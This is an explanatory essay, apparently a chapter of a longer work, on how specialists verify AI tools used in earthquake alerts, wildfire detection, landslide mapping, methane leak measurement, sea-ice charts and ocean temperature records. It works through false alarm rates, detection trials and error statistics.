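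The USGS explained the causes in January in *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). The software had misread data from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border as a single earthquake. Three stations gave false readings because communications between Reno and the ShakeAlert processing centres had malfunctioned. The seismometer at a fourth station was faulty. The fifth was in a town and had picked up local noise, which is common at urban stations but rarely strong enough to matter. ShakeAlert has safeguards against such signals, but the USGS says they "proved insufficient in this case".

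A specialist could not have stopped the alert in time. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025) gives predicted warning times of about 7 seconds for Carson City, 12 for Reno and 15 for South Lake Tahoe. A ten-second look at the recordings would have used up all of Carson City's warning and most of Reno's. In a real earthquake, each town would probably have had a few seconds less than predicted. The predictions match the time an S wave would take to reach each town from the supposed epicentre at 3.5 km per second, so they seem to allow no time for detecting the earthquake.

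For the nearest towns, then, the choice is between automatic alerts and none. Specialists can still supervise the system, but only by designing its checks beforehand and by cancelling false alerts and repairing faults afterwards.

Requiring several stations to agree is a much weaker check if the stations can fail together. Suppose each station has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a false reading at a particular moment. If five stations fail independently, the chance that all five are wrong at once is one in 10¹⁵. Now suppose a single communications fault, also with a one-in-1,000 chance, can cause false readings at three of them. A false alert then needs only that fault and a false reading at each of the other two stations. The chance rises to one in a billion, a million times higher. A specialist designing the check should therefore count independent communication links as well as stations.

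There is more time to check alerts for places farther from the epicentre. An S wave from the supposed epicentre would have taken about 53 seconds to reach Sacramento, 186 km away, where the system predicted only weak shaking. Software could alert nearby towns immediately but wait another ten seconds before alerting distant ones. In that time, the P waves of a real earthquake would spread about 60 km farther and reach more stations. If working stations in their path recorded nothing, the software could hold back the remaining alerts. Carson City would still have received the false alert, but San Francisco might not have.

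The USGS removed the earthquake from its website within moments of the alert. Withdrawing a false alarm quickly reduces the disruption, since people who have taken cover can get up and trains can start moving again. Operators also temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which prevented a repeat, but with fewer stations the system might have been slower to detect a real earthquake there.

The early findings fit the later account fairly well. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, told Graff that a faulty power system at one station had been a factor. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said the malfunctioning station had disrupted data transmission, and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data. Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), all members of Congress from California, wrote to the USGS to ask how the system validates anomalous readings before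 it alerts the public.

In January the USGS said it was changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast. The agency does not appear to have announced that the work is finished. The system has stayed in use, and in June 2026 it warned more than a million people of a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County (CBS News, *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*, 2026).

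Engineers can test a fix by replaying the false readings of 4 December through the new software, which should reject them. They also need to replay data from real earthquakes, because a stricter check can delay a genuine alert. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026) examines a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, which had few stations nearby. ShakeAlert's first estimate came 15 seconds after the earthquake began and put the magnitude at only 5.6. A check that waited for several more stations would have given people on the coast even less warning.

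This kind of supervision costs money long before any alert goes out. KFI AM 640's *California Earthquake Alert System Faces Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget proposal would cut ShakeAlert's funding by $25.2 million, and that Congress had not made a final decision by late November. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Earthquake early warning system coming to Nevada* (2026) reports that the USGS and the Nevada laboratory plan to extend the system to Nevada and will ask Congress for money to build it in fiscal year 2028.

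### Wildfire cameras and the people who check them

A wildfire usually takes minutes rather than seconds to become dangerous, so many camera networks have people check the AI's detections. In March 2026, AI flagged what looked like smoke on a camera in Arizona's Coconino National Forest. Analysts confirmed it was not cloud or dust, then alerted the state's forest service and its largest electricity company. Firefighters contained the fire before it grew past 7 acres (Pineda and Peterson, 2026, *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*).

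*Spatio-Temporal Data Model for Early Wildfire Detection* (2026) describes the procedure in Croatia, where a camera network covers 116 sites. Each camera cycles through eight fixed views about every two minutes, stopping at each for about 15 seconds. When the software detects smoke, it marks the picture on a video wall in one of seven regional centres. An operator can then stop the camera, zoom in by up to 32 or 40 times, and either notify the fire service or dismiss the alarm.

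Because it rotates, the camera takes about a minute, on average, to face smoke that appears at a random moment. An operator who decides within a minute therefore adds no more delay than the rotation does. But a minute can matter, since one of the Croatian fires was threatening a densely populated area three minutes after it broke out.

The Croatian researchers measured the software's delay on 46 recorded sequences containing 86 appearances of smoke. They started the clock at the first frame on which an expert had marked smoke, stopped it at the first correct detection, and counted any detection after more than ten minutes as a miss. Because the experts could trace a plume back to earlier frames, the clock often started before anyone watching live would have noticed the smoke. Programs given information about recent changes in the scene detected, on average, 2–5% more of the smoke than programs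 given only ordinary colour images.

The test did not include the operators, so it doesn't show how long they take or how often they dismiss a real fire. The network could find out by recording the time of every alarm and every decision. Staff could also check the same view an hour after dismissing an alarm, when a real fire would usually have grown. They should take particular care when the sun is low, because glare and reflections cause clusters of false alarms, in the morning on east-facing cameras and in the evening on west-facing ones. An operator who has just dismissed several false alarms may dismiss a real fire too.

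In Arizona, the human check seems to leave plenty of time. A meteorologist at Arizona Public Service, the electricity company, told Pineda and Peterson that the technology alerts the company about 45 minutes before the first 911 call, on average. Analysts verify detections before they send an alert, so the 45 minutes already accounts for the check. If the check takes five minutes, it shortens the head start from 50 minutes to 45.

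The average may be misleading, though, because a few remote fires that nobody reports for hours could account for much of it. A manager at the same company told Scientific American that the cameras had sometimes detected fires "10 to 15 to 25 minutes" before anyone called. In populated areas, where people report fires quickly, a five-minute check might use up the whole lead. But a call also independently confirms the detection, so a dispatcher who has both may not need to wait for an analyst.

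*Can AI fight wildfires* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) reports that in the nearly two months after Cal Fire, California's fire agency, first gained access to AI detections, the AI alerted it to 128 incidents before anyone called 911. Of these, 77 (60%) turned out to be fires. At that rate, if checking alerts removed 80% of the false alarms but the delay destroyed 30% of the benefit, checking would be worthwhile if sending a crew to a false alarm cost more than about 60% of what an early alert saves. If the delay destroyed only 5% of the benefit, the threshold would fall to about 10%.

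Cal Fire's more recent figures count fires but not false alarms. The AI identified 1,668 fires in 2024, 636 of them before a dispatch record existed, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *AI Cameras Catch Fires Early*. Security Today (2026) reports about 3,600 fires over a later 12 months, more than half of them detected before any 911 call. The AI has probably improved since 2023, but these figures can't show by how much.

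Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms in a network of this size. Microsoft reports that California's system processes more than 7 million images a day. If the AI wrongly flagged one image in 100,000, it would raise about 70 false alarms a day, compared with roughly ten real fires. Only one detection in eight would be real, so crews sent out automatically would mostly be looking for fires that did not exist. Neal Driscoll, who founded the Californian network, told Pineda and Peterson that human intervention keeps the risk of false alarms low and helps train the AI.

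Staff who can dismiss false alarms also allow the use of a more sensitive detector. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set the alarm thresholds of two small AI detectors to catch 95% of images containing fire or smoke. Both caught more than 99% of images with flames and smoke together, but only 91–92% of those with smoke alone, which is often the earliest sign of a wildfire. Stricter targets brought many more false alarms, partly because some of the missed images were too ambiguous for any threshold to catch. A network without staff might have to accept those misses to keep false alarms down.

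A second AI model could check warnings faster than a person, but the results so far are discouraging. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 112 camera images with smoke and 112 without. The models found 51–64% of the smoke images when they saw each image alone, and 55–74% when they also had a reference image. With the reference image, they wrongly reported smoke in up to 6% of the clear images. A checker that dismissed 26% of real fires, as the best of these models might, would lose as much as a delay that removed 26% of the benefit. These results only approximate how a checker would perform, because it would see images that a specialised detector had already flagged. Those might contain more obvious smoke, but also more clouds and fog that look like smoke.

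Checking warnings cannot help with fires that start out of the cameras' range. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) calculated which of 817 fires in California in 2024 started within range of a camera. Even with perfect detection, the network would have caught 49.8% at a range of 10 km and 92.8% at an optimistic 32 km. An agency therefore has to weigh spending on faster or more careful checking against spending on more cameras. Pano AI, which supplies cameras to Arizona Public Service, charges about $50,000 a year per camera, including a monitoring centre staffed day and night. At that price, the 71 cameras the electricity company planned to have by the end of summer 2026 would cost about $3.6 million a year.

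### The landslide map after the Taiwan earthquake

There is usually more time to check a landslide map than a fire alarm. On 3 April 2024, local time, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake set off landslides across Taiwan's mountainous east coast. Nava, Novellino and colleagues used AI to map 7,090 of them, covering 75 km², within about three hours of acquiring the satellite images (*AI-driven rapid landslide mapping following the 2024 Hualien earthquake in Taiwan*, 2025).

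The three hours do not include the wait for usable images. Cloud covered the area for about 15 days, and the optical images used for the detailed map date from 17 and 29 April. Radar can see through cloud, so Nava and colleagues also ran a second AI tool on radar images from 8 and 10 April. The tool took about 20 minutes and drew 262 boxes around places where the ground had probably changed. Even this rough map could not have been ready within five days of the earthquake.

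The detailed map had already taken two weeks, so another day of checking would have added only about 7% to the delay. The map came too late to help rescuers find people in the first hours, but engineers reopening roads or assessing unstable slopes could still use it. Waiting another day would do them little harm compared with sending crews to the wrong slopes. The radar boxes were more urgent, so it would make sense to release them immediately, marked as unchecked, and correct them later.

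Specialists had already mapped 814 landslides in the affected area by hand and used them to adapt the AI model to Taiwan. At a minute each, this would have taken one person more than 13 hours. Either several people shared the work or the three hours do not include it. The paper's account of processing times does not mention the manual mapping. The team also removed false detections on flat ground by hand and corrected some outlines.

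The AI model detected landslides in single images, so it could not distinguish new landslides from old ones. Nava and colleagues therefore also ran it on older images and subtracted the 2,617 landslides it found there. Those images ended in September 2023, so a landslide caused by heavy rain that winter would appear on the map as a result of the earthquake.

In the published discussion of the draft by Nava and colleagues, one of the journal's two referees wrote, "Validation is completely missing here." The other asked how to verify the map's accuracy and objected to the draft's statement that nobody had yet released an inventory of the earthquake's landslides. The team replied that they had compared the detections with images from before and after the earthquake, and added two further checks.

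One of the new checks compared the sizes of the landslides with those from other earthquakes. Small landslides are much more common than large ones, and an exponent describes how quickly their number falls as size increases. The AI map had an exponent of 2.0, close to the values of 2.04 to 2.15 for three earlier earthquakes. This similarity is weak evidence, because moving every landslide on the map to a random place would leave the exponent unchanged. The team's reply to the referees also gave values of 2.45 for a 2016 earthquake in New Zealand and 2.43 for another team's hand-drawn map of the Taiwan landslides. Either map of Taiwan would therefore have passed the test, although the two maps differ greatly.

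The team's other new check used that hand-drawn map, which contains only 1,243 landslides. Its makers had said they probably missed small ones because of cloud and limited image resolution. The most common landslide size was about 2,345 m² on their map and 343 m² on the AI map, and the AI probably found many small landslides that they had missed. But it also sometimes split one landslide into several pieces or merged neighbouring ones, so its count of 7,090 is not reliable by itself. Nava and colleagues report that many outlines on the two maps overlap, but they don't report what share of the 1,243 landslides the AI found.

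Neither check gives an error rate, but the random spot checks described for earthquake catalogues would work here too. At two minutes each, a geologist could check 300 of the AI's landslides in ten hours, and mapping a few valleys by hand would reveal landslides the AI missed. Nava and colleagues conclude that manual checks will remain necessary, and they are confident in using such tools after future earthquakes only if those checks are done.

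The University of Cambridge reports that Nava has since been working on a model that combines radar and optical images. He and his partners, including the European Space Agency, have also opened a competition to improve it. They want the model to produce maps showing how likely an image is to contain landslides, so that officials who did not build the tool can judge its output. The maps could also help a specialist choose which slopes to check first, if someone has tested whether their probabilities are right.

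Others are trying to make mapping faster. Three members of the Taiwan team helped to develop a new model, which *Rapid and robust landslide mapping from optical EO imagery* (Fang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents as an answer to the heavy computing demands of earlier ones. In *MAS-LAND*, Riche, Zeggada and colleagues describe a system of AI agents that maps landslides, identifies threatened roads and buildings and writes a report for emergency services within a few minutes of receiving and processing aerial photographs. They tested it on photographs taken after the May 2023 storms in Italy's Emilia-Romagna region.

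The system found 603 of 806 landslides, a recall of 75%, and had an F1 score of 71%. If both scores count landslides in the same way, about a third of its detections were false. An emergency service that sent crews to every detected site would waste many trips and still miss about a quarter of the landslides. A person could spend an hour checking the sites nearest to houses and main roads before the crews set out.

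The model could perform worse in a new disaster, because it was trained on 7,827 other landslides that geologists had mapped by hand after the same Italian storms. Nobody will have such a map within minutes of the next storm, so the emergency service will have to rely on a model trained on earlier disasters.

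## Checking AI in climate measurement

Nobody can go back to a gas field to measure what leaked from it last March, so an AI measurement of that leak can't be checked the way an AI landslide map can, by visiting the slope weeks later to see whether the ground moved. Unlike a forecast, the measurement also can't be compared with a later outcome. An error can therefore stay in a climate record for decades, and one that grows steadily will look like a change in the climate.

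### Random error and bias

Suppose 100 weather stations each measure the year's average temperature with an independent random error of 0.5 °C. Some read too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and the average of all the stations has a typical error of 0.5 / √100, or 0.05 °C. With 10,000 stations it would be 0.005 °C.

Now suppose that all the thermometers' readings also drift upward by 0.05 °C per decade, perhaps because they share a type of sensor that reads warmer as it ages. Averaging removes none of this error, however many stations there are. If the record shows warming of 0.2 °C per decade, a quarter of that trend comes from the drift, and after 40 years the record is 0.2 °C too warm.

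A specialist who approves readings one at a time has almost no chance of noticing the drift, because the random errors are ten times larger. She could compare the old sensor with a different type placed beside it. If each has a random error of 0.5 °C, the difference between their readings has a typical error of about 0.7 °C, so she needs about 800 pairs of readings before a steady difference of 0.05 °C is twice the standard error of the average difference.

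AI tools can introduce this kind of shared error because one program often processes the data from every station or satellite. If an agency retrains the program and the new version produces slightly higher readings, the whole record jumps on the day of the change. The agency can measure the jump by running both versions on the same few years of data, which costs little compared with maintaining a second set of thermometers.

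### How a satellite measures a methane leak

The UN Environment Programme's International Methane Emissions Observatory uses the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) to notify governments and companies of large methane leaks. MARS is an example of specialists checking an AI tool that measures something they usually can't measure themselves.

According to *Machine Learning for Methane Detection and Quantification from Space* (2024), satellites detect methane by its effect on reflected sunlight in the short-wave infrared, mostly at wavelengths near 1,650 or 2,300 nanometres. The space station's EMIT instrument splits the light finely enough to show methane's pattern. The Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites record only a few broad bands, but together they photograph most places every two days.

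*Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes MARS-S2L, the AI detector that UNEP uses for these broader-band images. A standard calculation first compares a band that methane darkens strongly with one that it barely affects. It then makes the same comparison on an earlier, clear image of the same site, so that anything permanent on the ground cancels out. The detector takes in the result, both original images, a cloud map and wind data. It estimates the probability that each pixel lies in a plume and flags the image if at least 100 connected pixels exceed a threshold.

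The calculation assumes that only the methane has changed between the two images. If the ground has become wetter or darker, or if there is thin cloud, cloud shadow or smoke in one of the images, the result can look just like a plume. An analyst therefore checks whether the shape follows a road or field boundary, and whether it points downwind from a plausible source. Labelling one image by hand can take up to five minutes.

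She also needs to know how fast the gas is escaping, which a single image doesn't show directly. The usual method adds up the extra methane in the plume and estimates how long the wind took to carry it there:

leak rate = effective wind speed × mass of methane in the plume / length of the plume

Effective wind speed corrects for the difference between the wind 10 m above the ground, which weather models provide, and the wind that moves the plume. Several teams calculate it as 0.34 times the 10 m wind plus 0.44 m/s. If a plume 1 km long contains 1,000 kg of methane and the 10 m wind is 3 m/s, the effective wind speed is 1.46 m/s. At that speed, gas takes about 11 minutes to travel the length of the plume, so the leak rate is 1.46 kg per second, or 5.3 tonnes an hour. If the 10 m wind is actually 4 m/s, the leak rate is 6.5 tonnes an hour.

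A wrong wind formula biases every estimate of a methane leak, while a wrong wind speed on one day causes a random error. *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* lists the methods of 15 teams that took part in a trial by Stanford and the University of Michigan. For the EMIT instrument, the Dutch space research organisation SRON and a team in Valencia used slightly different wind formulas. At a wind speed of 3 m/s, SRON's formula gives a leak rate 11% higher than Valencia's for the same plume.

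Seven of the 15 teams used wind data from the same reanalysis, ERA5. If ERA5 underestimates the wind at a site, all seven will underestimate the leak, and their agreement will look like confirmation. UNEP revised its wind formula for EMIT during the trial, which lowered its earlier estimates. If it had applied the new formula only to new images, leaks worldwide would have appeared to shrink in late 2025.

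### What the detector finds and what analysts do with it

Mateo-Garcia and colleagues trained MARS-S2L on images from before 2024 and tested it on 43,529 images from 2024, in which analysts had confirmed 1,813 plumes. The table compares MARS-S2L at two thresholds with an older AI model and a simple cut-off applied to the methane calculation. The last two columns are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

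| Method | Plumes found | Plume-free images flagged | Number of plumes found | Number of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cut-off | 79% | 69% | 1,430 | 28,800 |
| Older AI model | 47% | 10% | 850 | 4,200 |
| MARS-S2L, threshold 0.5 | 79% | 8% | 1,430 | 3,300 |
| MARS-S2L, threshold 0.98 | 58% | 1% | 1,050 | 420 |

Plumes appear in only 4% of the images, so with a false positive rate of 8%, false flags outnumber true ones by more than two to one. The observatory's page for the program's code, UNEP IMEO, therefore warns users to validate every positive result.

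The stricter threshold would remove most of the false flags but also miss about 380 plumes. To keep them, analysts have to look at roughly 3,300 more images. At five minutes an image, that is about 45 minutes of work for each extra plume, which seems little time to spend on finding a leak of several tonnes an hour.

The detector performed well at 697 sites that were not in its training data, finding 78% of plumes and again flagging 8% of plume-free images. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues also ran it on 10,434 scenes from around the world, which they assumed contained no methane plumes, and it flagged 9%. The rate was higher in some regions, reaching 15% in Syria.

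UNEP monitors more than 3,800 sites, which produce about 50,000 images a month. At five minutes per image, checking them all would take 26 full-time analysts. At the rates measured in the test, the detector would flag about 5,500 images a month, which five analysts could check in a little over half their working hours. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues likewise say that a team of five can handle the incoming data, while manual searching would need dozens of people. UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that analysts now process 12 to 15 times more data than before.

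After the analysts confirm a plume, someone must also work out which facility is leaking and who owns it. No complete, up-to-date database of owners exists, so UNEP couldn't send its notices automatically even with a perfect detector. Each notice includes a picture of the plume, the estimated leak rate and the number of earlier detections at the site. A case manager follows up a few days later to ask what the operator found.

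This review takes time, but the delay matters less than it does for an earthquake alert because many large leaks last for months or years. UNEP aims to send notices within 15 days of the satellite's observation. A short release, however, may end before anyone has downloaded the image.

### The plumes that nobody labelled

The detector found 79% of the plumes that analysts had already identified. This figure does not account for leaks too faint for the analysts to see. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimated how many such leaks there are by assuming that the number of leaks rises as their size decreases, in the same regular way as it does among large leaks. Below a certain size, the analysts' list contains fewer leaks than this pattern predicts. The gap implies that even a careful search of Sentinel-2 images finds 90% of leaks only if they release about 2.5 tonnes an hour or more. This estimate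 depends on small leaks following the same pattern as large ones.

Two analysts who search the same images separately can also estimate how many plumes they both missed. Suppose one finds 60 plumes, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second analyst found 40 of the first one's 60, so she seems to find about two-thirds of all plumes. If her 50 are two-thirds of the total, there are 75 plumes. The two analysts found 70 between them, so they missed five. This works only if they miss plumes independently. A faint plume over dark ground is hard for both to see, so the true number of missed plumes is probably higher.

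UNEP can't make this calculation under its routine, because the second analyst confirms the plumes the first one found instead of searching the images herself. If two analysts separately searched a few hundred images a year, UNEP could make the estimate and compare the detector's results with both analysts' lists.

UNEP frequently retrains its plume detector, MARS-S2L, on all the data it has. If analysts look mainly at flagged images, a plume the detector misses may enter the next training set as an example of clean air, and the new version would learn to miss it too. Analysts do still find some plumes without the detector. UNRIC reports that AI-assisted workflows had identified 80–85% of the confirmed detections before expert review, which leaves 15–20% for people to find. Checking a random sample of unflagged images, as a seismic network can do with raw recordings, would show whether analysts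 are finding enough of the plumes the detector misses.

Růžička and colleagues left the location of each image out of the version of their EMIT detector that they put into service. Including it slightly improved test scores and reduced false alarms, but they reasoned that the program might memorise where leaks had occurred before, which would make it worse at finding new ones. The analysts who review its output do see the location.

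The number of confirmed plumes also doesn't reliably show whether the world's emissions are rising. UNEP keeps adding sites and satellites and improving its detectors, all of which increase the count even if emissions stay the same. Clouds, snow and dark surfaces hide plumes in much of Russia and China, so the map of confirmed plumes partly reflects where deserts make them easier to detect. To measure a trend, UNEP would have to run one version of the detector on images from the same sites and satellites for the whole period.

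### Releasing gas on purpose

In a controlled-release test, researchers release methane at a metered rate while a satellite passes overhead. On other passes they release nothing. The teams that analyse the images don't know which passes had a release until they have submitted their answers. Those answers can then be checked against the true emissions, which are unknown for ordinary leaks.

Mateo-Garcia and colleagues ran MARS-S2L on images from tests that Stanford held in 2021 and 2022. It found every release above 3 tonnes an hour and five of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes an hour, and it raised no false alarms. But the tests included only 17 releases, so at most four were above 3 tonnes an hour. A detector that finds only half of releases that large would have about a 6% chance of finding all four. Only six passes had no release, and a detector with an 8% false positive rate would have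 about a 60% chance of raising no false alarms on them.

*Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* describes a much larger trial, which ran throughout 2025 and covered 12 satellite systems. Teams had 30 days after each quarter to submit their results, and the organisers revealed what they had released only after that deadline. The table shows the results of the seven teams that analysed Sentinel-2 images. Teams took part in different quarters and excluded different cloudy images, so they did not all judge the same set.

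| Team | How it identified plumes | Releases found | False alarms when nothing was released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbio Earth | AI | 38 of 50 (76%) | 23 of 42 (55%) |
| Geolabe | AI | 8 of 13 (62%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Momentick | AI | 37 of 69 (54%) | 12 of 63 (19%) |
| ARKA | Analysts | 4 of 14 (29%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Kayrros | Analysts outlined plumes by hand | 12 of 69 (17%) | 0 of 62 |
| UNEP | AI, then analysts | 1 of 63 (2%) | 0 of 59 |
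| Nanjing University | Partly automatic | 0 of 67 | 0 of 63 |

Across all the satellites, teams using AI-based methods raised false alarms in 58 of the 302 cases (19%) where no methane was released, compared with 13 of 317 (4%) for teams using other methods. The organisers call this strong statistical evidence that AI-based methods have a higher false positive rate. However, 57 of the 58 false alarms came from two companies, Orbio Earth and Momentick. The organisers' calculation also treats every case as independent, although several teams often judged the same image. The result is therefore good evidence about those two companies' programs, but much weaker evidence about AI in general. For the satellites better suited to methane, the organisers found no significant difference between AI and other methods.

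UNEP's team also used AI, and had no false alarms in about 100 cases across five instruments. Its analysts probably deserve much of the credit. At its usual false alarm rate of 8%, the detector would have wrongly flagged about seven of the 92 Sentinel-2 and Landsat images without a release. The desert test site may have been easier than most, but the detector is unlikely to have got all 92 right on its own.

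The drawback was that UNEP missed nearly all the releases on those two satellites, finding four of 91. With EMIT and two similar instruments, it found 55 of 66. Many of the releases may have been too small for MARS-S2L to detect reliably, since the organisers' system could not release gas fast enough to include one less sensitive satellite instrument. But Momentick found more than half of them in Sentinel-2 images, with far fewer false alarms than guessing would produce, so the images contained some usable information. The published results don't show whether UNEP's detector failed to flag the releases it missed or its analysts dismissed them. UNEP could find out by comparing the detector's original output with the answers it submitted, and would then know whether to retrain the detector or change how analysts review its output.

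Such caution may well be right for a body that sends notices to governments. At UNEP's monitored sites, where 4% of images contain a plume, Momentick's Sentinel-2 results would produce about eight false reports for every real one, and Orbio Earth's about 17. A ministry that received those reports unchecked would soon stop reading them. A company looking for leaks at its own wells might prefer the more sensitive program, since a false report would lead only to an unnecessary site visit.

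The trial differed from ordinary monitoring because the teams knew where to look. SRON's analysts noted cases where they could see a faint signal at the release point but would not have reported it with confidence in everyday work. Controlled releases also take place at only a few convenient sites, and results from an American desert give little information about how well a team would detect methane from an offshore platform or a field in Venezuela.

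### What operators find on the ground

An operator who visits the site can confirm a leak that analysts have seen only in satellite data. In Kazakhstan, inspectors traced one plume to a faulty valve, which they replaced in April 2025, and satellite observations then showed that the emissions had stopped. In Libya, MARS-S2L detected a leak at a site nobody had suspected, and the company traced the gas to tanks of used drilling mud.

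Few operators reply, though. UNEP (2026) reported in June that only 13% of its alerts had received a response. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports feedback on just over 170 of more than 1,500 notified oil and gas sources. According to that feedback, most of the plumes came from short, permitted events. Operators may be more willing to reply when they have an innocent explanation, so the other sources could be quite different. UNEP wants countries to respond to 80% of major leaks by 2030, which would give its analysts a far more representative check on their work. The responses still wouldn't reveal leaks the analysts had missed, because UNEP sends no alerts for those.

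By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed that operators had dealt with 46 major sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). Part of the evidence for such a claim is a series of images without a plume. If a satellite has a chance d of detecting the leak on each pass, and the passes are independent, the chance of n images without a detection while the gas is still escaping is

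(1 − d)ⁿ

If the detector finds a large leak 79% of the time, the chance that it misses the leak in three cloud-free images is about 1%. For a small leak that it finds only 5% of the time, the chance is 86%, and analysts would need 59 cloud-free images to bring it below 5%. At one image every two days, that would take about four months without clouds.

The chance of detection also changes from day to day because strong wind thins a plume. UNEP's staff are working on this problem (Montesino-SanMartin, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2026, *Observation-conditioned probability of detection for satellite methane point sources*). A missed detection on a calm, clear day should count for more than one on a windy day.

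The evidence for the best-known success, the end of a leak at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria, is fairly strong. Gas had been escaping there since at least 1999, at an average of about 3 tonnes an hour in 2024, and both satellite observations and the operator's statements indicate that the leak stopped that October. The estimate that this prevents 27,500 tonnes of methane emissions a year is less certain. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues averaged the leak rates from individual images and multiplied by the hours in a year. Averaging many images reduces the effect of random errors in the wind data, but if the wind formula gives results that are 10% too high, the annual figure is 2,500 tonnes too high however many images they use.

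### When the experts disagree about the ice

Testers cannot create a known amount of sea ice to check an AI tool that maps ice from satellite data. They can compare the tool's output with ice charts, which analysts draw largely from radar images, but *Uncertainty-Aware Sea-Ice Type Mapping with Multiple Ice Charts* notes that analysts can draw quite different charts from the same image. A score based on one analyst's chart therefore combines the tool's errors with the analyst's.

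A second analyst makes it possible to separate the tool's errors from the analyst's. Suppose two analysts each estimate the percentage of ice cover in many areas, and their estimates typically differ by 14 percentage points. If their errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the difference, 14² or 196, is twice the error variance of one analyst. Each analyst's error variance is therefore 98, and their typical error is about 10 points. Now suppose the AI tool typically differs from an analyst by 12 points. The variance of that difference, 144, is the analyst's error variance plus the tool's, so the tool's is 144 − 98, or 46, and its typical error is about 7 points. In this example, the tool is more accurate than the analysts whose charts it was scored against, although someone looking only at the score would put its error at 12 points.

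The calculation makes the tool look better than it is if the tool learned from the same analysts, because it will repeat some of their mistakes. Calm open water and thin new ice, for example, can both look dark on radar. If every analyst tends to read such areas as water, they will agree with one another and with a tool trained on their charts, and a ship will meet ice that none of them reported. Adding more analysts wouldn't help. An observer on a ship, or a sharp optical image taken on a clear day, could show the mistake because neither depends on how ice reflects radar.

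An agency can measure how often its analysts agree on the type of ice. If two of them assign the same type to 80% of areas, a tool that agrees with each of them 80% of the time is doing about as well as another analyst would. The agency can't tell from their charts whether a tool that reaches 85% is better than one that reaches 80%, because the extra agreement might come only from copying an analyst's habits more closely. Specialists would do better to spend their time on the areas where the analysts disagree and look for other evidence of which type of ice was there.

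### Gaps in temperature records and faulty ocean sensors

Long temperature records have gaps, especially near the poles and in earlier centuries. Averaging only the areas with data can distort a trend. Suppose thermometers cover 90% of the planet, and that part warms by 0.2 °C per decade while the rest warms by 0.6 °C. The true average is 0.24 °C per decade, but the thermometers show 0.2 °C. A neural network can fill in the missing areas using patterns learned from climate models or reanalyses. If those sources overstate polar warming, however, the network may add their error to the record.

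Testers can check such a program by hiding some readings and asking it to reconstruct them. Hiding single stations makes the test too easy, because a neighbouring station often has nearly the same temperature, just as neighbouring pixels make landslide maps look more accurate than they are. Hiding several years of readings from a whole region is a better test. For the nineteenth century, testers can take a recent, well-measured year, keep only the readings from places that had a thermometer in 1880, and see how well the program recovers the rest. This test still assumes that the patterns of warm and cold areas were similar in 1880.

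How testers score a program matters as much as which data they hide. Suppose one program has a typical error of 0.3 °C in each place but no drift, while another has a typical error of only 0.1 °C but drifts warmer than the hidden readings by 0.05 °C per decade. The second program maps any particular month more accurately and would have the smaller average error, but the first gives a better estimate of global warming because its errors cancel over many places and years. Testers should therefore report the average signed error for each decade as well as the average size of the errors.

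The ocean record relies heavily on floats that drift with the currents, sink to about 2,000 m and measure temperature and salinity on the way up. Most are never recovered, so their sensors can't be recalibrated in a laboratory. An AI program trained on experts' past decisions could reject obviously faulty readings, such as one far from its neighbours. A sensor error that grows slowly is harder to detect because each reading looks plausible. An oceanographer can compare the float's readings from deep water, where salinity changes very little from year to year, with measurements from a nearby ship. If the float shows the deep water becoming saltier but the ship's measurements don't, the float's sensor is probably at fault. Other floats are a less reliable check if their sensors came from the same faulty batch.

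Quality control can also remove a real change from a climate record. Suppose a program rejects any ocean temperature reading that is unusually warm or cold by the standards of 1980–2010. As the ocean warms, the program will reject more correct warm readings and fewer correct cold ones, so the remaining record will show too little warming. A specialist who reviews each rejection might approve every one, since each reading is unusual by those standards. She would see the problem only by counting how many warm and cold readings the program rejects each year.

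### Comparing three instruments

If three instruments measure the same thing with independent errors, the differences between them reveal how large each one's random error is, even though nobody knows the true value. Suppose a satellite, a float and a ship repeatedly measure the temperature of the same patches of sea. When two readings are subtracted, the true temperature cancels out and only their errors remain, so the variance of each difference is the sum of two error variances. Say these are 0.10 for satellite minus float, 0.13 for satellite minus ship and 0.05 for float minus ship, all in °C squared. Adding the first two counts the satellite's error variance twice and the others once each. Subtracting the third leaves only the satellite's share:

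satellite's error variance = (0.10 + 0.13 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.09

The satellite's typical random error is therefore 0.3 °C. The same steps give 0.1 °C for the float and 0.2 °C for the ship.

This method can't detect a bias that all three sources share. If one drifts away from the other two, it is the most likely to be wrong, but a specialist still has to find a physical cause before correcting it, because the other two may have drifted together. The method also requires the sources to have independent errors, and an AI tool can easily break this condition. If a program learned to convert satellite images into temperatures by matching float readings, its errors will partly follow those of the floats. The satellite and floats will then seem more accurate than they are, and the ship, which may be the most accurate of the three, will seem less accurate.

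## Checking language models that answer hazard questions and translate warnings

A language model is an AI program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. An emergency manager can ask one which slopes are likely to fail in an earthquake, and the US National Weather Service (NWS) uses language models to translate its forecasts and warnings. A translated warning normally comes without probabilities like those a methane detector gives for each pixel, which help an analyst decide where to look. A sentence with a mistake can also read as smoothly as the sentences around it.

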